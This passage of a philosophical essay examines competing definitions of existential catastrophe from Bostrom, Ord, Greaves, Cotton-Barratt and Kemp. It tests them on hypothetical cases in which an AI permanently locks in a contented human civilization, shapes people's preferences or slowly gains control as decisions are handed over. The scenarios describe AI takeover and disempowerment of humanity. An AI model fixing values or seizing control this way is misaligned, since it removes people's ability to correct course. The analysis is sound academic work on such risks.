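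The comparison with an uneducated child is less secure. We know roughly what education does for people because we can look at educated adults, but nobody can look at a grown-up humanity. *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, Kritika Maheshwari's review of the book, reports the philosopher James Lenman's objection to such comparisons. Humanity is now in its childhood if it lasts another million years, but in its old age if it ends tomorrow. A person's stage of life does not depend in this way on what happens to them next.

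Maheshwari suggests that Ord could reply that humanity's goal is to achieve its full potential, and that humanity is still very young on a geological timescale. But this raises the question of how anyone could establish whether humanity has already fulfilled its potential. The Earthbound people might say that they have, like adults who have finished growing, and that further technology would be no more useful to them than extra height would be to an adult.

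Ord's definition does not by itself show that people who want such a future are wrong. Aird reads the definition as referring to whatever moral theories one finds credible, and does not settle whether humanity staying on Earth forever would be an existential catastrophe. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* applies the same idea to suffering. If reducing suffering matters enough, anything short of almost eliminating it might be an existential catastrophe. Someone with that view might care only whether the Earthbound AI had prevented suffering, not how many planets people had settled.

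Ord's own expectations go far beyond Earth. He tells the Future of Life Institute that people could settle the whole galaxy if they could travel about seven light years at a time, and that some of its stars will still be burning in ten trillion years. The Earthbound people would spend a billion years, one ten-thousandth of that time, on one planet. Ord would probably regard their civilization as a catastrophe for this reason, but he could give up this view about what is valuable without changing the definition.

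### Three readings of potential

Even someone who shares Ord's view of what is valuable needs to know how to combine a set of possible futures into a single measure of potential. Ord deliberately leaves this open. In a note to his second chapter, he considers two interpretations, and Greaves discusses a third, plain expected value.

On the first of Ord's readings, humanity's potential is the value of the best future still open to it, however unlikely that future is.

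If potential is instead the expected value of the future, the probability that people will choose badly counts too.

Ord's other reading uses the expected value of the future, assuming humanity acts as well as it can. This accounts for the possibility of bad luck but not of bad decisions.

In the earlier example, a contented civilization is worth 10 units and has a 1 percent chance of escaping to a future worth 1,000, which we will assume is the best possible. Before the lock-in, the future had an expected value of 400, or 800 if humanity acted as well as it could. On the first reading, humanity has lost nothing, because the best future is still possible. Plain expected value falls from 400 to 19.9, a loss of 95 percent. The remaining reading depends on what a determined effort to escape would achieve. If it would raise the chance of success to 5 percent, potential falls from 800 to 59.5,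 a loss of about 93 percent. If it would raise the chance to 90 percent, potential rises to 901.

The table shows whether each test case is an existential catastrophe on each reading. The answers depend on the assumptions that the best futures are worth many times as much as a contented life on Earth, and that the good missing from the mature case accounts for most of the attainable value. Anyone who rejects these assumptions can answer "no" throughout.

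| Case | Best future still open | Expected value | Expected value if humanity acts as well as it can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthbound | Yes, if escape is impossible | Yes, if escape is very unlikely | Yes, unless a determined effort would have a good chance |
| Mature | Yes, if the values can never change | Yes, if change is very unlikely | Yes, unless a determined effort would have a good chance |
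| Shaped preferences | As in the Earthbound case | Yes, and escape is less likely because nobody wants it | As in the Earthbound case |
| Open door | No | Yes | No |

The open-door civilization could still choose any of the futures it had before, so its potential is intact on the first reading. It would also do very well if it acted as well as it could. It never will, and only plain expected value accounts for that. Shaped preferences likewise affect only expected value, because they make people less likely to try to escape but do not change what would happen if they tried.

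The answers in the last column also depend on who counts as part of humanity. If a superintelligent caretaker does, humanity could act well by having the caretaker lift its ban, and the Earthbound case would not be a catastrophe. Ord tells the Future of Life Institute that he would include artificial successors as long as they "could actually fulfill the potential that we have", but would leave out successors of very little value. The AI in the Earthbound case is able to fulfill that potential but has goals that prevent it, and Ord does not say whether ability or goals should decide. Presumably he would leave this AI out, because otherwise a takeover by an AI with the wrong goals would not be a catastrophe if the AI were capable enough.

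Ord does not always seem to use the same reading. In the interview he says that humanity's potential is the value of the best worlds it could "realistically" reach, which is close to the first reading. But in the book he counts a collapse of civilization as an existential catastrophe even if a remote chance of recovery remains, and such a chance is enough to keep the best future open. He may have meant "realistically" to exclude remote chances. If so, potential depends on probabilities, which is one of Greaves's reasons for preferring expected value.

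Ord's first example of a desired dystopia, a world that never recognizes some injustice, is harder to fit to either reading in his note. Its people might be able to recognize the injustice at any time and still never do so. This looks like the open-door case, which is a catastrophe only if potential depends on what people will actually do. Ord may be assuming that some obstacle, such as a dominant ideology, prevents them from recognizing it. Without an obstacle, his example supports the expected-value reading, which isn't in his note.

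### The terrible futures that also close

Maheshwari raises a different problem. If potential consists of all the futures open to humanity, it includes futures full of war, genocide and mass suffering. Extinction would then be bad partly because it rules out those futures, which is an odd reason to regret extinction. Maheshwari thinks Ord could easily fix this by restricting potential to good futures, or by saying that extinction is bad because humanity loses a future in which it fulfills its positive potential.

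These repairs work well enough for extinction, where Ord's point is that something good is lost. They work less well for a contented lock-in, because its founders may have wanted above all to prevent terrible futures. They might argue that an AI powerful enough to lock in a good world could equally have locked in a horrible one, and that they gave up the best outcomes to be safe from the worst. If potential includes only good futures, that safety doesn't count in their favor.

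Suppose humanity faces an even chance of a future worth 1,000 and one worth −1,000, so the expected value is zero. An AI then permanently fixes a contented world worth 10. Humanity has lost 99 percent of its potential if we measure potential by the best future still open, but its prospects have improved if we measure them by expected value. People who accept Ord's short definition can therefore disagree about whether the founders caused or prevented a catastrophe.

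### Ord's reasons for caring about potential

Ord gives several reasons for protecting humanity's future besides the number of future people, and says that people need to accept only one of them. He tells the Future of Life Institute that the usual argument, which multiplies a small chance of extinction by something like 10³⁰ future lives, always seemed to him "a bit like a trick". Most of his other reasons apply much less strongly to a contented lock-in than to extinction.

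The most obvious reason to avoid an existential catastrophe is that it would be terrible for the people alive at the time. Ord allows that there could be exceptions, such as everyone painlessly disappearing at the end of their natural lives. A contented lock-in would be another exception.

Ord also appeals to the past, drawing on the statesman Edmund Burke's idea of a partnership between generations. He says that people today have inherited knowledge and institutions from some 10,000 generations and would be the worst of them all if they failed to pass these on. The Earthbound civilization passes its inheritance on for ten million lifetimes, so it has not failed in the way that people who destroy an inheritance have. One could still complain that it never adds anything, since Ord values the way each generation improved on what it received.

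Another reason is that Earth may be the only place in the universe with intelligent life. The Earthbound civilization also does fairly well on this count, at least until the planet becomes uninhabitable. Ord's appeal to civilizational virtues, such as patience and prudence, counts both for and against it. A society that lives peacefully for a billion years is hardly impatient, but its founders may have been extremely imprudent to make an irreversible choice so early.

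The argument from scale and quality remains, but it supports the verdict only if much better futures were available. *Are existential risks just about humanity?* quotes another of Ord's concerns, which does not depend on numbers. He says that humans are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons, and that if they fail, the "capacity to push towards what is best or what is just" will vanish. This is probably the best argument in Ord's work for treating the shaped-preferences case as worse than the Earthbound case. An AI that forms people's preferences to suit an arrangement may destroy their ability to judge that arrangement. The open-door civilization still has that ability, even if its members are too satisfied to use it.

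### The long reflection

If people can want a dystopia, popular support is not enough to make it safe to permanently fix a civilization's values. Ord proposes postponing that choice until humanity has reached existential security, a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low (Aird 2020, *What is existential security?*). Humanity would then enter a "long reflection", taking as much time as it needs to work out what kind of future would be best. People would avoid irreversible steps until they were confident enough about where those steps led. They would set out to fulfill humanity's potential only after this reflection.

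An AI that fixed values early would skip this period, even if everybody agreed with the values. Ord (2020), in *The Long Reflection*, an excerpt from the book, describes how concern about animals and the environment became widespread only after industry had severely damaged both in the twentieth century. If an AI had fixed the prevailing values of 1900, with nearly everyone's approval, it would have prevented later generations from correcting a blind spot about animals. Today's values presumably have blind spots too.

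Agreement is imperfect evidence that an idea is true because, as Ord warns in *The Precipice*, truth is only one of the things that help an idea spread and last. He recommends encouraging rigorous debate because it gives true ideas a greater advantage. An institution that stopped people from pursuing unsettling arguments, like the one Finnveden and colleagues imagine, would remove that added advantage.

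Ord estimates that waiting reduces humanity's potential by only about one part in five billion a year, because the expansion of the universe moves some galaxies permanently out of reach. Reflecting for 10,000 years would lose one part in 500,000. If fixing values now added even one percentage point to the chance of losing everything, then by this measure it would be worth waiting up to 50 million years to avoid the extra risk.

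That calculation leaves out the risks of waiting. Even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction each year would be an expected loss 5,000 times as large as the loss from receding galaxies. Existential security therefore has to come first. Somebody also has to stop rash or ambitious people from locking in their own values while everyone else is still thinking, which could take thousands of years. An institution strong enough to do that could be hard to remove if it went wrong, so the long reflection may need a limited lock-in of its own.

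Contentment is a different kind of obstacle. A satisfied population has little reason to begin a long inquiry into whether its way of life is a mistake, so the open-door civilization may never reflect on this even though it is free to.

Humanity might also reflect for 10,000 years and then decide to stay on Earth as its caretaker. That would fulfill humanity's potential if it was the best future, but if a much better one was available, it would be a desired dystopia, however carefully people had thought about it. Reflection makes such a mistake less likely, but on most views it does not determine what is best. Some philosophers would say instead that the best future is the one people would choose after reflecting for long enough. On that view, even a hasty lock-in would not be a catastrophe if people would have chosen the same future after reflection.

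## Cotton-Barratt and Ord: a large loss of expected value

Five years before Ord's *The Precipice*, the technical report *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord 2015) defined an existential catastrophe as any event that destroys "a large fraction of expected value". This definition does not mention potential. Cotton-Barratt and Ord reach it by testing two older definitions on totalitarian regimes. In each case, we can ask what would change if the regime's subjects were content.

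### From extinction to expected value

The simplest definition Cotton-Barratt and Ord consider is that an existential catastrophe is an event that ends the existence of our descendants. This is easy to understand but gives an odd result in their Example A. A totalitarian regime takes over the Earth, and mass surveillance rules out rebellion or escape. Thousands of years later, ash from a supervolcano makes farming fail for decades, and everyone dies. On the simple definition, the eruption is the existential catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think the worst of the damage came much earlier, because after the takeover something was bound to wipe out humanity eventually.

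If the regime's subjects had lived well for those thousands of years, the eruption would have destroyed something worth having, and so would have caused a larger share of the damage. The size of that share depends on what the takeover had already ruled out.

Under Bostrom's definition, the catastrophe in Example A is the takeover, because it permanently destroyed humanity's potential. But in Example B, humanity has a slight chance of escaping the regime. If this takeover is not an existential catastrophe, the term excludes an event that people should avoid for exactly the same reasons. If it is one and humanity later escapes, the loss was not permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that potential isn't binary. Expected value comes in degrees, so a takeover can remove most but not all of it.

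### Two catastrophes under one regime

Suppose the future has an expected value of 1,000 before the takeover, life under the regime is worth nothing, and there is a 5 percent chance of an escape that would restore the full 1,000. The takeover reduces expected value to 50. If the regime later closes the last way out, expected value falls to zero. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count both events as existential catastrophes because each destroys most of the expected value at the time, even though the second loss is far smaller in absolute terms.

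Under a contented regime, losing the last chance of escape may not be a catastrophe. The civilization in the example above is worth 10 units and has a 1 percent chance of escaping to a future worth 1,000. Losing that chance reduces expected value from 19.9 to 10, or by just under half. The better life is under the regime, the smaller the share of expected value that depends on escape. But a plague that killed everyone in this civilization would be an existential catastrophe in its own right, even if humanity had already lost far more value in the original lock-in.

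### Existential eucatastrophe

If humanity does escape, expected value rises again. Cotton-Barratt and Ord use "existential eucatastrophe" for an event that leaves much more expected value than there was before, and "existential hope" for the chance of such an event. J. R. R. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe", using the Greek prefix for "good", to describe the sudden happy turn near the end of many fairy tales. According to a comment in the online discussion *Increasing existential hope as an effective cause*, early drafts used only "existential eucatastrophe", until somebody pointed out that most readers would see "catastrophe" in it and assume it meant something bad.

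The origin of life was probably an existential eucatastrophe, since the planet's future may have become much more valuable when life appeared. The rise of intelligence may have been another, if it was not inevitable. Greaves adds the industrial revolution and, as future candidates, the settlement of space and friendly advanced AI. Greaves also proposes that an event counts only if it increases expected value by an amount at least comparable to the expected value that humanity's future already had.

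By that standard, even a contented lock-in could be a eucatastrophe. If a war was about to destroy humanity, so that humanity's future had an expected value of only 5 units, an AI that secured a contented world worth 10 units would double that value.

### Value as whatever we care about

Cotton-Barratt and Ord use "value" for whatever "we care about and want in the world", so their definition does not settle whether contentment is enough. In an online discussion of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, a critic objected that the definition depends entirely on a vague word, and that for Christians, proof that their religion was a hoax would count as an existential catastrophe. One of the two replied that they had left value subjective on purpose, and that people with different moral frameworks can be expected to disagree about some events.

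The verdict then depends on who "we" are. In the shaped-preferences case, people born under the AI care about the arrangement they live in, and by their own standards little may be missing. Their ancestors may have wanted something quite different. One participant in the discussion listed existential risks that do not involve extinction, including a future in which all remaining humans have values dramatically different from one's own. "We" most naturally means whoever applies the definition, which at present is people living before any lock-in. But the Earthbound people could apply it too, and reach the opposite verdict without making a mistake.

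Another participant doubted that losing a small chance of something enormously valuable should count as a catastrophe. The reply was that Bostrom had exactly this situation in mind, because a small chance of settling the galaxy may account for much of the future's expected value. A second point in the reply was that people normally want the term to cover getting stuck on a path without further progress, even if billions of people live good lives on it. This is very nearly the Earthbound case, and the reply depends on a theory of value on which those billions of good lives are a small part of what was possible.

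Anders Sandberg points out in *A bit of existential hope for Christmas (and beyond)* that expected value can be infinite or undefined under theories of value that set no upper limit on how good the future could be. If it is infinite both before and after a lock-in, one cannot say what fraction was lost. Sandberg suggests using stochastic dominance in such cases. Roughly, one prospect dominates another if it offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. This works when an event only removes good futures. A contented lock-in usually removes the worst futures as well, so it makes a tolerable outcome more likely and a magnificent one less likely. Neither prospect then dominates the other, so the test does not rank them.

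### Greaves's formula

Greaves, whose paper *The Monist* published in 2024, makes the expected-value definition precise. In one version, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V, p] − E[V, p(· | C)] > α × (E[V, p] − E[V, p(· | X)])

The symbols have the following meanings:

- V is the value of each way the world could go.
- p is the set of probabilities that a particular evaluator has at a particular time, and E[V, p] is the average of V weighted by those probabilities.
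- p(· | C) is the same set of probabilities on the assumption that C occurs.
- X is the immediate but painless extinction of humanity.
- α is the loss threshold, a fraction below 1.

The left side is the expected value that the event removes. The bracket on the right is what immediate extinction would remove, which Greaves takes to be the expected value of humanity's future. Greaves suggests 90 percent for α but considers 50 percent reasonable too, and thinks some vagueness is desirable because the concept itself is vague. The choice of α matters for contented civilizations because a lock-in that removed 70 percent of the expected value would be an existential catastrophe at a threshold of 50 percent but not at 90 percent.

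Subtracting the value that would remain after human extinction excludes value that has nothing to do with humanity. Suppose distant aliens will enjoy 9,000 units of value whatever happens on Earth, and humanity's future is worth 1,000. Without the subtraction, human extinction would not be an existential catastrophe, because it would destroy only a tenth of all value. The subtraction also removes the need to decide where zero lies on the scale of value.

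The formula only works if extinction would be bad. Someone who expects the future to contain more suffering than happiness might give it an expected value of −100, and extinction a value of zero. With α at 90 percent, the right side of the formula is −90. An event that changes nothing removes zero value, which is more than −90, so it would count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves says people with such views need a different benchmark.

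Greaves's preferred definition also requires the loss to be permanent, to exclude a case in which a sadist creates and tortures an astronomical number of people this century and life then returns to normal. This could reduce expected value as much as extinction would, but it is unlike the disasters people worry about. Vasco Grilo, commenting on Greaves, welcomes the word "permanent" because it also excludes an extinction after which another intelligent species evolves.

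Requiring the loss to be permanent could bring back the difficulty in Example B, unless permanence is judged by the probabilities at the time of the event. If prospects for every later period look much worse after the takeover, the expected loss is permanent in this sense, even if humanity later gets lucky.

### Whose probabilities count

Cotton-Barratt and Ord say they mean objective probabilities. In the online discussion of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, one of them explained that this was to avoid counting discoveries as catastrophes. If astronomers learned that a comet was about to hit the Earth, everyone's expectations would collapse, but the catastrophe would be the comet, not the news. The same author suggested thinking of the probabilities that a well-informed but not perfectly informed outsider would assign.

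Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) raises the same problem for personal probabilities. If the loss is measured by a person's own expectations, then learning that the universe is much smaller than they thought could be an existential catastrophe. Greaves points out that a bad mood could also be one if it made somebody pessimistic enough about the future.

Greaves prefers evidential probabilities, which measure how strongly a body of evidence supports a claim, whether or not anyone has worked this out. A bad mood can't change them, but new evidence can. Sudden drops in expected value based on these probabilities are therefore a poor guide to when catastrophes happen. After extinction, no one would be left to become more pessimistic. A hidden dictatorship might last forever while its subjects reasonably expected it to fall. If they later got proof that it was permanent,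 their prospects would suddenly seem much worse, even though their situation hadn't changed.

The alternative is to take the probabilities at one time and work out what they would be, supposing the event happens. There are two ways to do this, and they can give different results.

### Secret lock-in

Greaves compares them with a case called Secret lock-in. A dictatorship takes over the world and makes life grim for almost everyone. A resistance movement forms, and people hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. But powerful AI has made the regime permanent, and only its inner circle knows this. Let D be the event that everyone else finds out. Intuitively, the takeover was the catastrophe, and D is just how people learn of it.

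Conditioning on D means discarding every possibility in which D doesn't happen and rescaling the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to one. Suppose that, given what people know before D, there are 1,000 equally likely possibilities. In 100 of them the regime is permanent, and in 50 of those 100, people find convincing proof that it is. In the other 900 the regime can be overthrown, but in two of those, people find equally convincing evidence that is misleading. Suppose also that the future is worth 1,000 if the regime can be overthrown and nothing otherwise, so that expected value starts at 900. Conditioning on D leaves 52 possibilities, and the regime can be overthrown in only two of them. Expected value therefore falls to about 38, a loss of 96 percent, which makes the discovery itself an existential catastrophe by this method.

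Counterfactual imaging means asking what would happen if D occurred, while holding fixed whatever D could not have caused. The probability of each possibility without the discovery moves to the most similar possibilities that contain it. *Decision and foreknowledge* describes an imaging function as a rule that takes a possible world and returns the probabilities of what would result there if someone acted in a certain way. Since finding proof does not make a regime permanent, the regime can still be overthrown in the same 900 possibilities, and in nearly all of them the proof is now misleading. Expected value remains 900, so the discovery is not a catastrophe.

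Newcomb's problem illustrates this distinction. You can take only a closed box, or take both it and an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, conditional probabilities favor taking only the closed box, because doing so is strong evidence that it contains the million. Causal probabilities favor taking both, because your choice cannot change what the closed box already contains. Philosophers still disagree about which choice is rational.

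Greaves prefers imaging but does not think the choice matters much in practice. Calling the discovery a catastrophe would not lead anyone to waste resources on preventing it, because people could hardly make bad news less likely without also giving up the chance of good news.

### The same lock-in with contented people

Suppose instead that life under the hidden lock-in is pleasant. An AI has fixed the civilization's values, everyone believes they could vote for something different next year, and nobody ever learns otherwise. To judge the lock-in itself, we start from the probabilities before it happened and suppose that it happens. Conditioning and imaging will usually give the same result here, because the lock-in causes the loss. If the loss is large enough, the lock-in is an existential catastrophe, even though no member of the civilization ever has reason to suspect it.

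Contented people are also less likely than oppressed people to discover that their civilization is permanently fixed. Under a dictatorship, each failed revolt is some evidence that revolt is hopeless. People who never try to change anything get no such evidence, so they may be unable to tell whether change is still possible.

If they did find out, the news might itself have effects, which imaging would take into account. It might permanently spoil their contentment. If that contentment was most of the value they had left, the discovery would be a further existential catastrophe because of its effect on them. But if the arrangement had survived only because nobody knew about it, the news might help them change course. Under imaging, the discovery could then count as a eucatastrophe, even if it counted as a catastrophe under conditioning.

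### Known catastrophes and higher-level chances

If the probabilities are evidential, the definition has a problem with lock-ins that everybody already knows about. Greaves imagines people in 2023 evaluating a permanent totalitarian lock-in that happened in 2010. They already take it into account, so supposing that it happened doesn't change the expected value, and relative to 2023 it is not an existential catastrophe. The same would be true for Earthbound children who learned in school when the AI took control, and for everyone born in the next billion years.

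Greaves replies that whether an event is an existential catastrophe may be relative to a time. The children can say that the takeover was one relative to what people knew beforehand, though not relative to what the children themselves know. Greaves also compares the difficulty to an old puzzle about how evidence that scientists already have can support a new theory. That puzzle presumably has a solution, and the same kind of solution should work here.

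One could avoid the problem by comparing objective chances at two times. An existential catastrophe then occurs between the two times if the expected value of humanity's future falls by more than α times its value at the earlier time. In Secret lock-in, the chance of recovery drops when the regime takes over, and the discovery does not lower it further.

Greaves suggests taking these chances from higher-level descriptions of the world. They cannot come from fundamental physics, because if physics is deterministic, the actual future has always had a chance of 1 and nothing that happens can change expected value. In the higher-level sense, a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads whatever the physics. President Kennedy was speaking of such chances when he put the risk of war in the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even.

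But there are many higher levels, including biology, psychology and social science, and it is unclear which one should count. They might well give different answers in the open-door case. If we describe only the civilization's laws and institutions, we find nothing that would stop it from changing course, so a change over a billion years may look fairly likely. If we include its members' psychology, we see that they will never want to change course. Greaves leans toward evidential probabilities because making the definition depend on a level of description complicates it.

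### Whether a gradual slide is an event

All these versions, except the one that compares two times, define an existential catastrophe as an event. But many of the most likely routes to a contented lock-in involve no obvious event. People might hand decisions to AI systems one at a time, find each change convenient, and eventually be unable or unwilling to take back control of any of those decisions.

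Kasirzadeh (2024) notes in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that Ord's book treats an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event" rather than a combination of events that is bad in sum. Kasirzadeh proposes an alternative for AI, in which smaller disruptions accumulate until society is so fragile that a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. A civilization could slide into a contented but permanently fixed state without any such shock or collapse.

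Other writers have been more willing to include slow losses. Convergence Analysis would include Paul Christiano's scenario of AI taking the world off course, in which there may be no moment when people agree that things have gone wrong. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes extinction, collapse and disempowerment. It puts gradual permanent disempowerment in a separate branch if no specified catastrophe is involved, which avoids the question of whether such disempowerment is itself a catastrophe.

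Philosophers use "event" in wider and narrower senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Events* (2002) describes a classic division that includes accomplishments, which take time, such as climbing a mountain; achievements, which are instantaneous, such as reaching the top; and states, such as knowing the way. Ord's decisive moment resembles an achievement. A slide into lock-in is more like the climb, so it can be an event even if it takes centuries, while being locked in is a state. But the comparison with a climb may fail, because a climb has a summit, and the chance of turning back might shrink for centuries without ever reaching a point of no return.

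Whether the slide is an existential catastrophe can depend on whether it counts as one event. Suppose each of eleven steps removes 20 percent of the remaining expected value. Each step falls well short of even a 50 percent threshold, but together they remove 91 percent. The slide as a whole is therefore an existential catastrophe even at a 90 percent threshold, although no single step is. Comparing expected value at two times captures the whole loss, provided the times are far enough apart. This seems better than judging each step separately, because otherwise an AI could avoid causing an existential catastrophe by spreading the same loss over many steps.

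A civilization that merely fails to do something is harder to classify. Cotton-Barratt and Ord observe that Bostrom's definition compares humanity with the best it could become, so failing to achieve a eucatastrophe itself counts as a catastrophe. They find it more natural to think about events than non-events. Greaves similarly suggests that never founding a self-sufficient settlement beyond Earth is not an event, although founding the first one would be. An event that made settlement much less likely could still be an existential catastrophe. A contented population that never leaves Earth may therefore not have suffered an existential catastrophe, unless something happened to make it so contented or reluctant to leave.

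### Applying the definition to the four cases

Let B be the expected value of the future just before the lock-in, W the value of the contented civilization if it stays as it is, F the value of its future if it escapes, and q the chance that it does. If we measure all the values from immediate extinction as zero, and B is positive, the lock-in meets Greaves's threshold when

(1 − q)W + qF < (1 − α)B

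With α at 90 percent, the contented civilization counts as an existential catastrophe only if its prospects are worth less than a tenth of what humanity could expect before. Carlsmith observes that a definition of this kind requires explicit premises about B, the current expected value of the future. Nobody has a reliable estimate of B, which depends on how likely extinction and terrible futures were and how good the best futures could have been.

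In the Earthbound case, q is close to zero, so the verdict depends on how W compares with B. To compare them, we need to know how much value there is in a billion contented people at a time, and how much more a typical unfixed future would have contained. Bostrom's definition had a problem with whether the AI that runs the planet counts as part of the civilization. Here, that matters only if it affects the value of the outcome.

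The mature case depends on what the missing good is worth and how likely humanity was to get it without the lock-in. Suppose the good accounts for 95 percent of the attainable value, but only one in a hundred of the unfixed futures would have included it, and the rest would have been just like the mature civilization. If the attainable value is 100, the mature civilization is worth 5, and B, the expected value without the lock-in, is 5.95. The lock-in reduces expected value by only 16 percent, so it is not an existential catastrophe by this definition, although Bostrom could still call the result a flawed realization.

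W is lower in the shaped-preferences case than in the Earthbound case if satisfaction counts for less when an AI has produced it. One also has to decide whether to calculate W and B by these people's values or their ancestors'.

In the open-door case, q is the chance that satisfied people will do something they are free to do. The case stipulates that they never will, so q is effectively zero for anyone who knows this, and the result is the same as for the Earthbound case if the two civilizations are otherwise alike. But one also has to identify the event that made q so low, and there may not have been one. If humans always had a 99.9 percent chance of settling down contentedly in a world worth 10 and a 0.1 percent chance of a future worth 1,000, then B was only 10.99. The loss from settling down is 9 percent of B, far below either threshold.

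## Two alternatives: counting only extinction, or measuring loss by degree

Under all three definitions, whether the mature case counts as an existential catastrophe depends on a theory of value. Some critics would avoid this by counting only extinction, which people can recognize without such a theory. Others still care about lost value but would measure how large the loss is instead of deciding whether it is large enough to count as an existential catastrophe.

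### The case for counting only extinction

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) gives the fullest argument for a narrower concept. Cremer and Kemp trace all three definitions to what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism (the view that the best outcome has the greatest sum of well-being) and strong longtermism (the view that the far future can matter more than anything else in some of today's choices). People who hold these views have an obvious reason to regret a civilization that stays small and simple, a reason that someone who holds none of them may lack.

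In one of their examples, which is almost the Earthbound case without the AI, humans live sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress. Bostrom's definition puts this in the same category as a nuclear war that soon kills everyone, and Cremer and Kemp expect many people to find it unintuitive to treat the two as morally equivalent. Bostrom doesn't quite do that, since he allows that some existential catastrophes would be fairly benign. But maxipok, his rule of thumb, treats them alike because it depends only on the total probability of existential catastrophe.

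It is harder to establish how unusual the techno-utopian values are. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6 percent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, a much broader view than total utilitarianism. They also cite a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association in which 90 percent of the 760 respondents were male. Neither survey shows what the general public wants from the far future, and Cremer and Kemp call for better surveys and more public deliberation. They accept that an unpopular view may be correct, but argue that it is risky to base the study of a danger to everyone on values that few people share.

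Ord's definition and the expected-value definition let people supply their own values, but Cremer and Kemp think this neutrality is superficial and doesn't answer the objection. Ord counts a permanent return to life without farming as an unrecoverable collapse, and they complain that he doesn't explain why people need agriculture to fulfill their potential. Someone who cares most about virtue, freedom or equality might not think agriculture is necessary. Bostrom at least makes his definition's commitment to technology explicit, so readers can reject it.

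In the published version of the paper, Cremer and Kemp (2024) conclude that defining existential risk by lost value "invariably ties the field to a particular group's value system". That seems too strong, because different groups can apply the expected-value definition with their own values. But these groups will then get different lists of catastrophes, so the term will no longer refer to one set of events for everyone to work on.

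Their objection to Ord's long reflection matters more for contented civilizations. Ord wants humanity to reach safety first and work out its potential afterwards. But to know whether it is safe, humanity has to know which futures would destroy its potential, and the reflection is partly meant to work that out. This hardly matters for an asteroid, because nearly everyone agrees that an impact would remove good options, but it matters a great deal for a contented lock-in. Some people would see the Earthbound AI as protection against war and therefore as a step toward safety, while others would see it as the catastrophe they wanted to be safe from.

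Cremer and Kemp propose dividing the subject. Researchers would study the causes of global catastrophes and extinction as scientifically as they can. Separately, they would study whether extinction is bad ("extinction ethics") and which forms of society are better than others ("existential ethics"). A contented lock-in would fall under existential ethics, where people could debate its merits without first putting it in the same category as nuclear war. The division might also stop the press from reporting Ord's one-in-six estimate for existential catastrophe as a chance of extinction, as it has done repeatedly.

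People who share the techno-utopian values may also want a narrower term. One critic strongly favors counting every additional happy life, but thinks it biases the discussion to define existential catastrophe so that it includes everyone adopting a rival view about population. The same critic complains that the term combines how long civilization lasts with how well it goes. An interstellar civilization might survive until the end of the universe and merely be less happy than it could have been. It seems odd to call this an "existential" problem, and the best ways to make the future longer may differ from the best ways to make it happier.

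### What a descriptive definition would settle

Extinction needs a careful definition. The best candidate Greaves finds is the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". Under this definition, the survival of descendants on other planets or of sentient successors would count as avoiding extinction, but the survival of unrelated aliens would not.

All four test cases contain sentient beings, so none is an extinction while it lasts. But the Earthbound people presumably die out when the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable, and whether that is premature depends on what the word means. If it means sooner than necessary, their extinction is premature, because the civilization could have lasted far longer by settling other star systems. The critic of the terminology accepts this, and would class permanent confinement to Earth as premature extinction because most of the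 lost value comes from dying out early. If "premature" means sooner than would be good, the definition is no longer purely descriptive.

The same critic suggests asking how likely civilization is to reach the stars, which is a factual question. The answer distinguishes the Earthbound civilization, which never gets there, from the mature one, which probably already has. But the answer doesn't depend on how happy the Earthbound people are or how much of what matters the mature civilization has.

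Cotton-Barratt and Ord each suggested to Greaves, in correspondence, that a purely descriptive definition might have advantages. For example, it might suit scientific settings that discourage evaluative language. Greaves answers that scientists can study a scenario, such as an AI lock-in, in neutral terms even if somebody chose it for evaluative reasons.

A descriptive definition may also have an advantage for people with different values, though it can only change what they disagree about. Suppose "existential catastrophe" meant never settling another star system. Someone who wants humanity to fill the galaxy and someone who wants it to look after the Earth would agree that staying on Earth is a catastrophe, but disagree about whether that is bad. Under an evaluative definition, they would agree that existential catastrophes are terrible, but disagree about whether this is one. Greaves sees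 no clear reason to prefer either kind of disagreement. The descriptive definition would at least let the two people work together to estimate how likely the outcome is, which is much of what Cremer and Kemp want.

### What extinction leaves out

Greaves objects that counting only extinction leaves out the permanent dictatorship and other outcomes that are about as bad, such as a war or pandemic that leaves a small population at subsistence level forever, or extreme climate change that permanently leaves the Earth able to support far fewer people. Even people who doubt that extinction would be very bad are likely to want a term that covers some of these outcomes.

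In all these cases, total welfare falls massively because there are fewer people, their lives are worse, or both. Contented people do not have bad lives, so the objection applies to them only if there are too few of them or they lack some other important good. The climate case is closest to the Earthbound case, since it need not make extinction come sooner and the remaining people might live well. Someone who thinks a smaller happy population is no great loss can accept Greaves's objection for the dictatorship and still not count the Earthbound case as an existential catastrophe.

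Counting only extinction also makes some drastic measures look safe. An AI that kept a billion people on Earth and prevented wars, dangerous research and engineered diseases might protect humanity very well against extinction for a billion years. Someone who measured only the risk of extinction over that period would have no reason to object to it. Cremer and Kemp presumably would object. They criticize Bostrom for proposing ubiquitous surveillance to avert catastrophe, and they want researchers to ask whether protective measures are proportionate and who gets to choose them. They acknowledge that answering these questions requires some existential ethics, so people who study extinction risk separately would still need it whenever somebody proposed to prevent extinction by fixing a society in place.

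Another reason to count only extinction is that nothing else may last. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Guive Assadi call this view persistence skepticism. If even dictatorships and changes in values eventually fade, one should maximize the chance that civilization of human origin survives. They point out that this rule would give no reason to work on AI alignment, because an AI that killed everyone would carry on a civilization of human origin. They reject the view because they expect that lock-in could last. A persistence skeptic would say that the four test cases could never happen, but could still agree that they would be catastrophes if they did.

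### Trajectory changes

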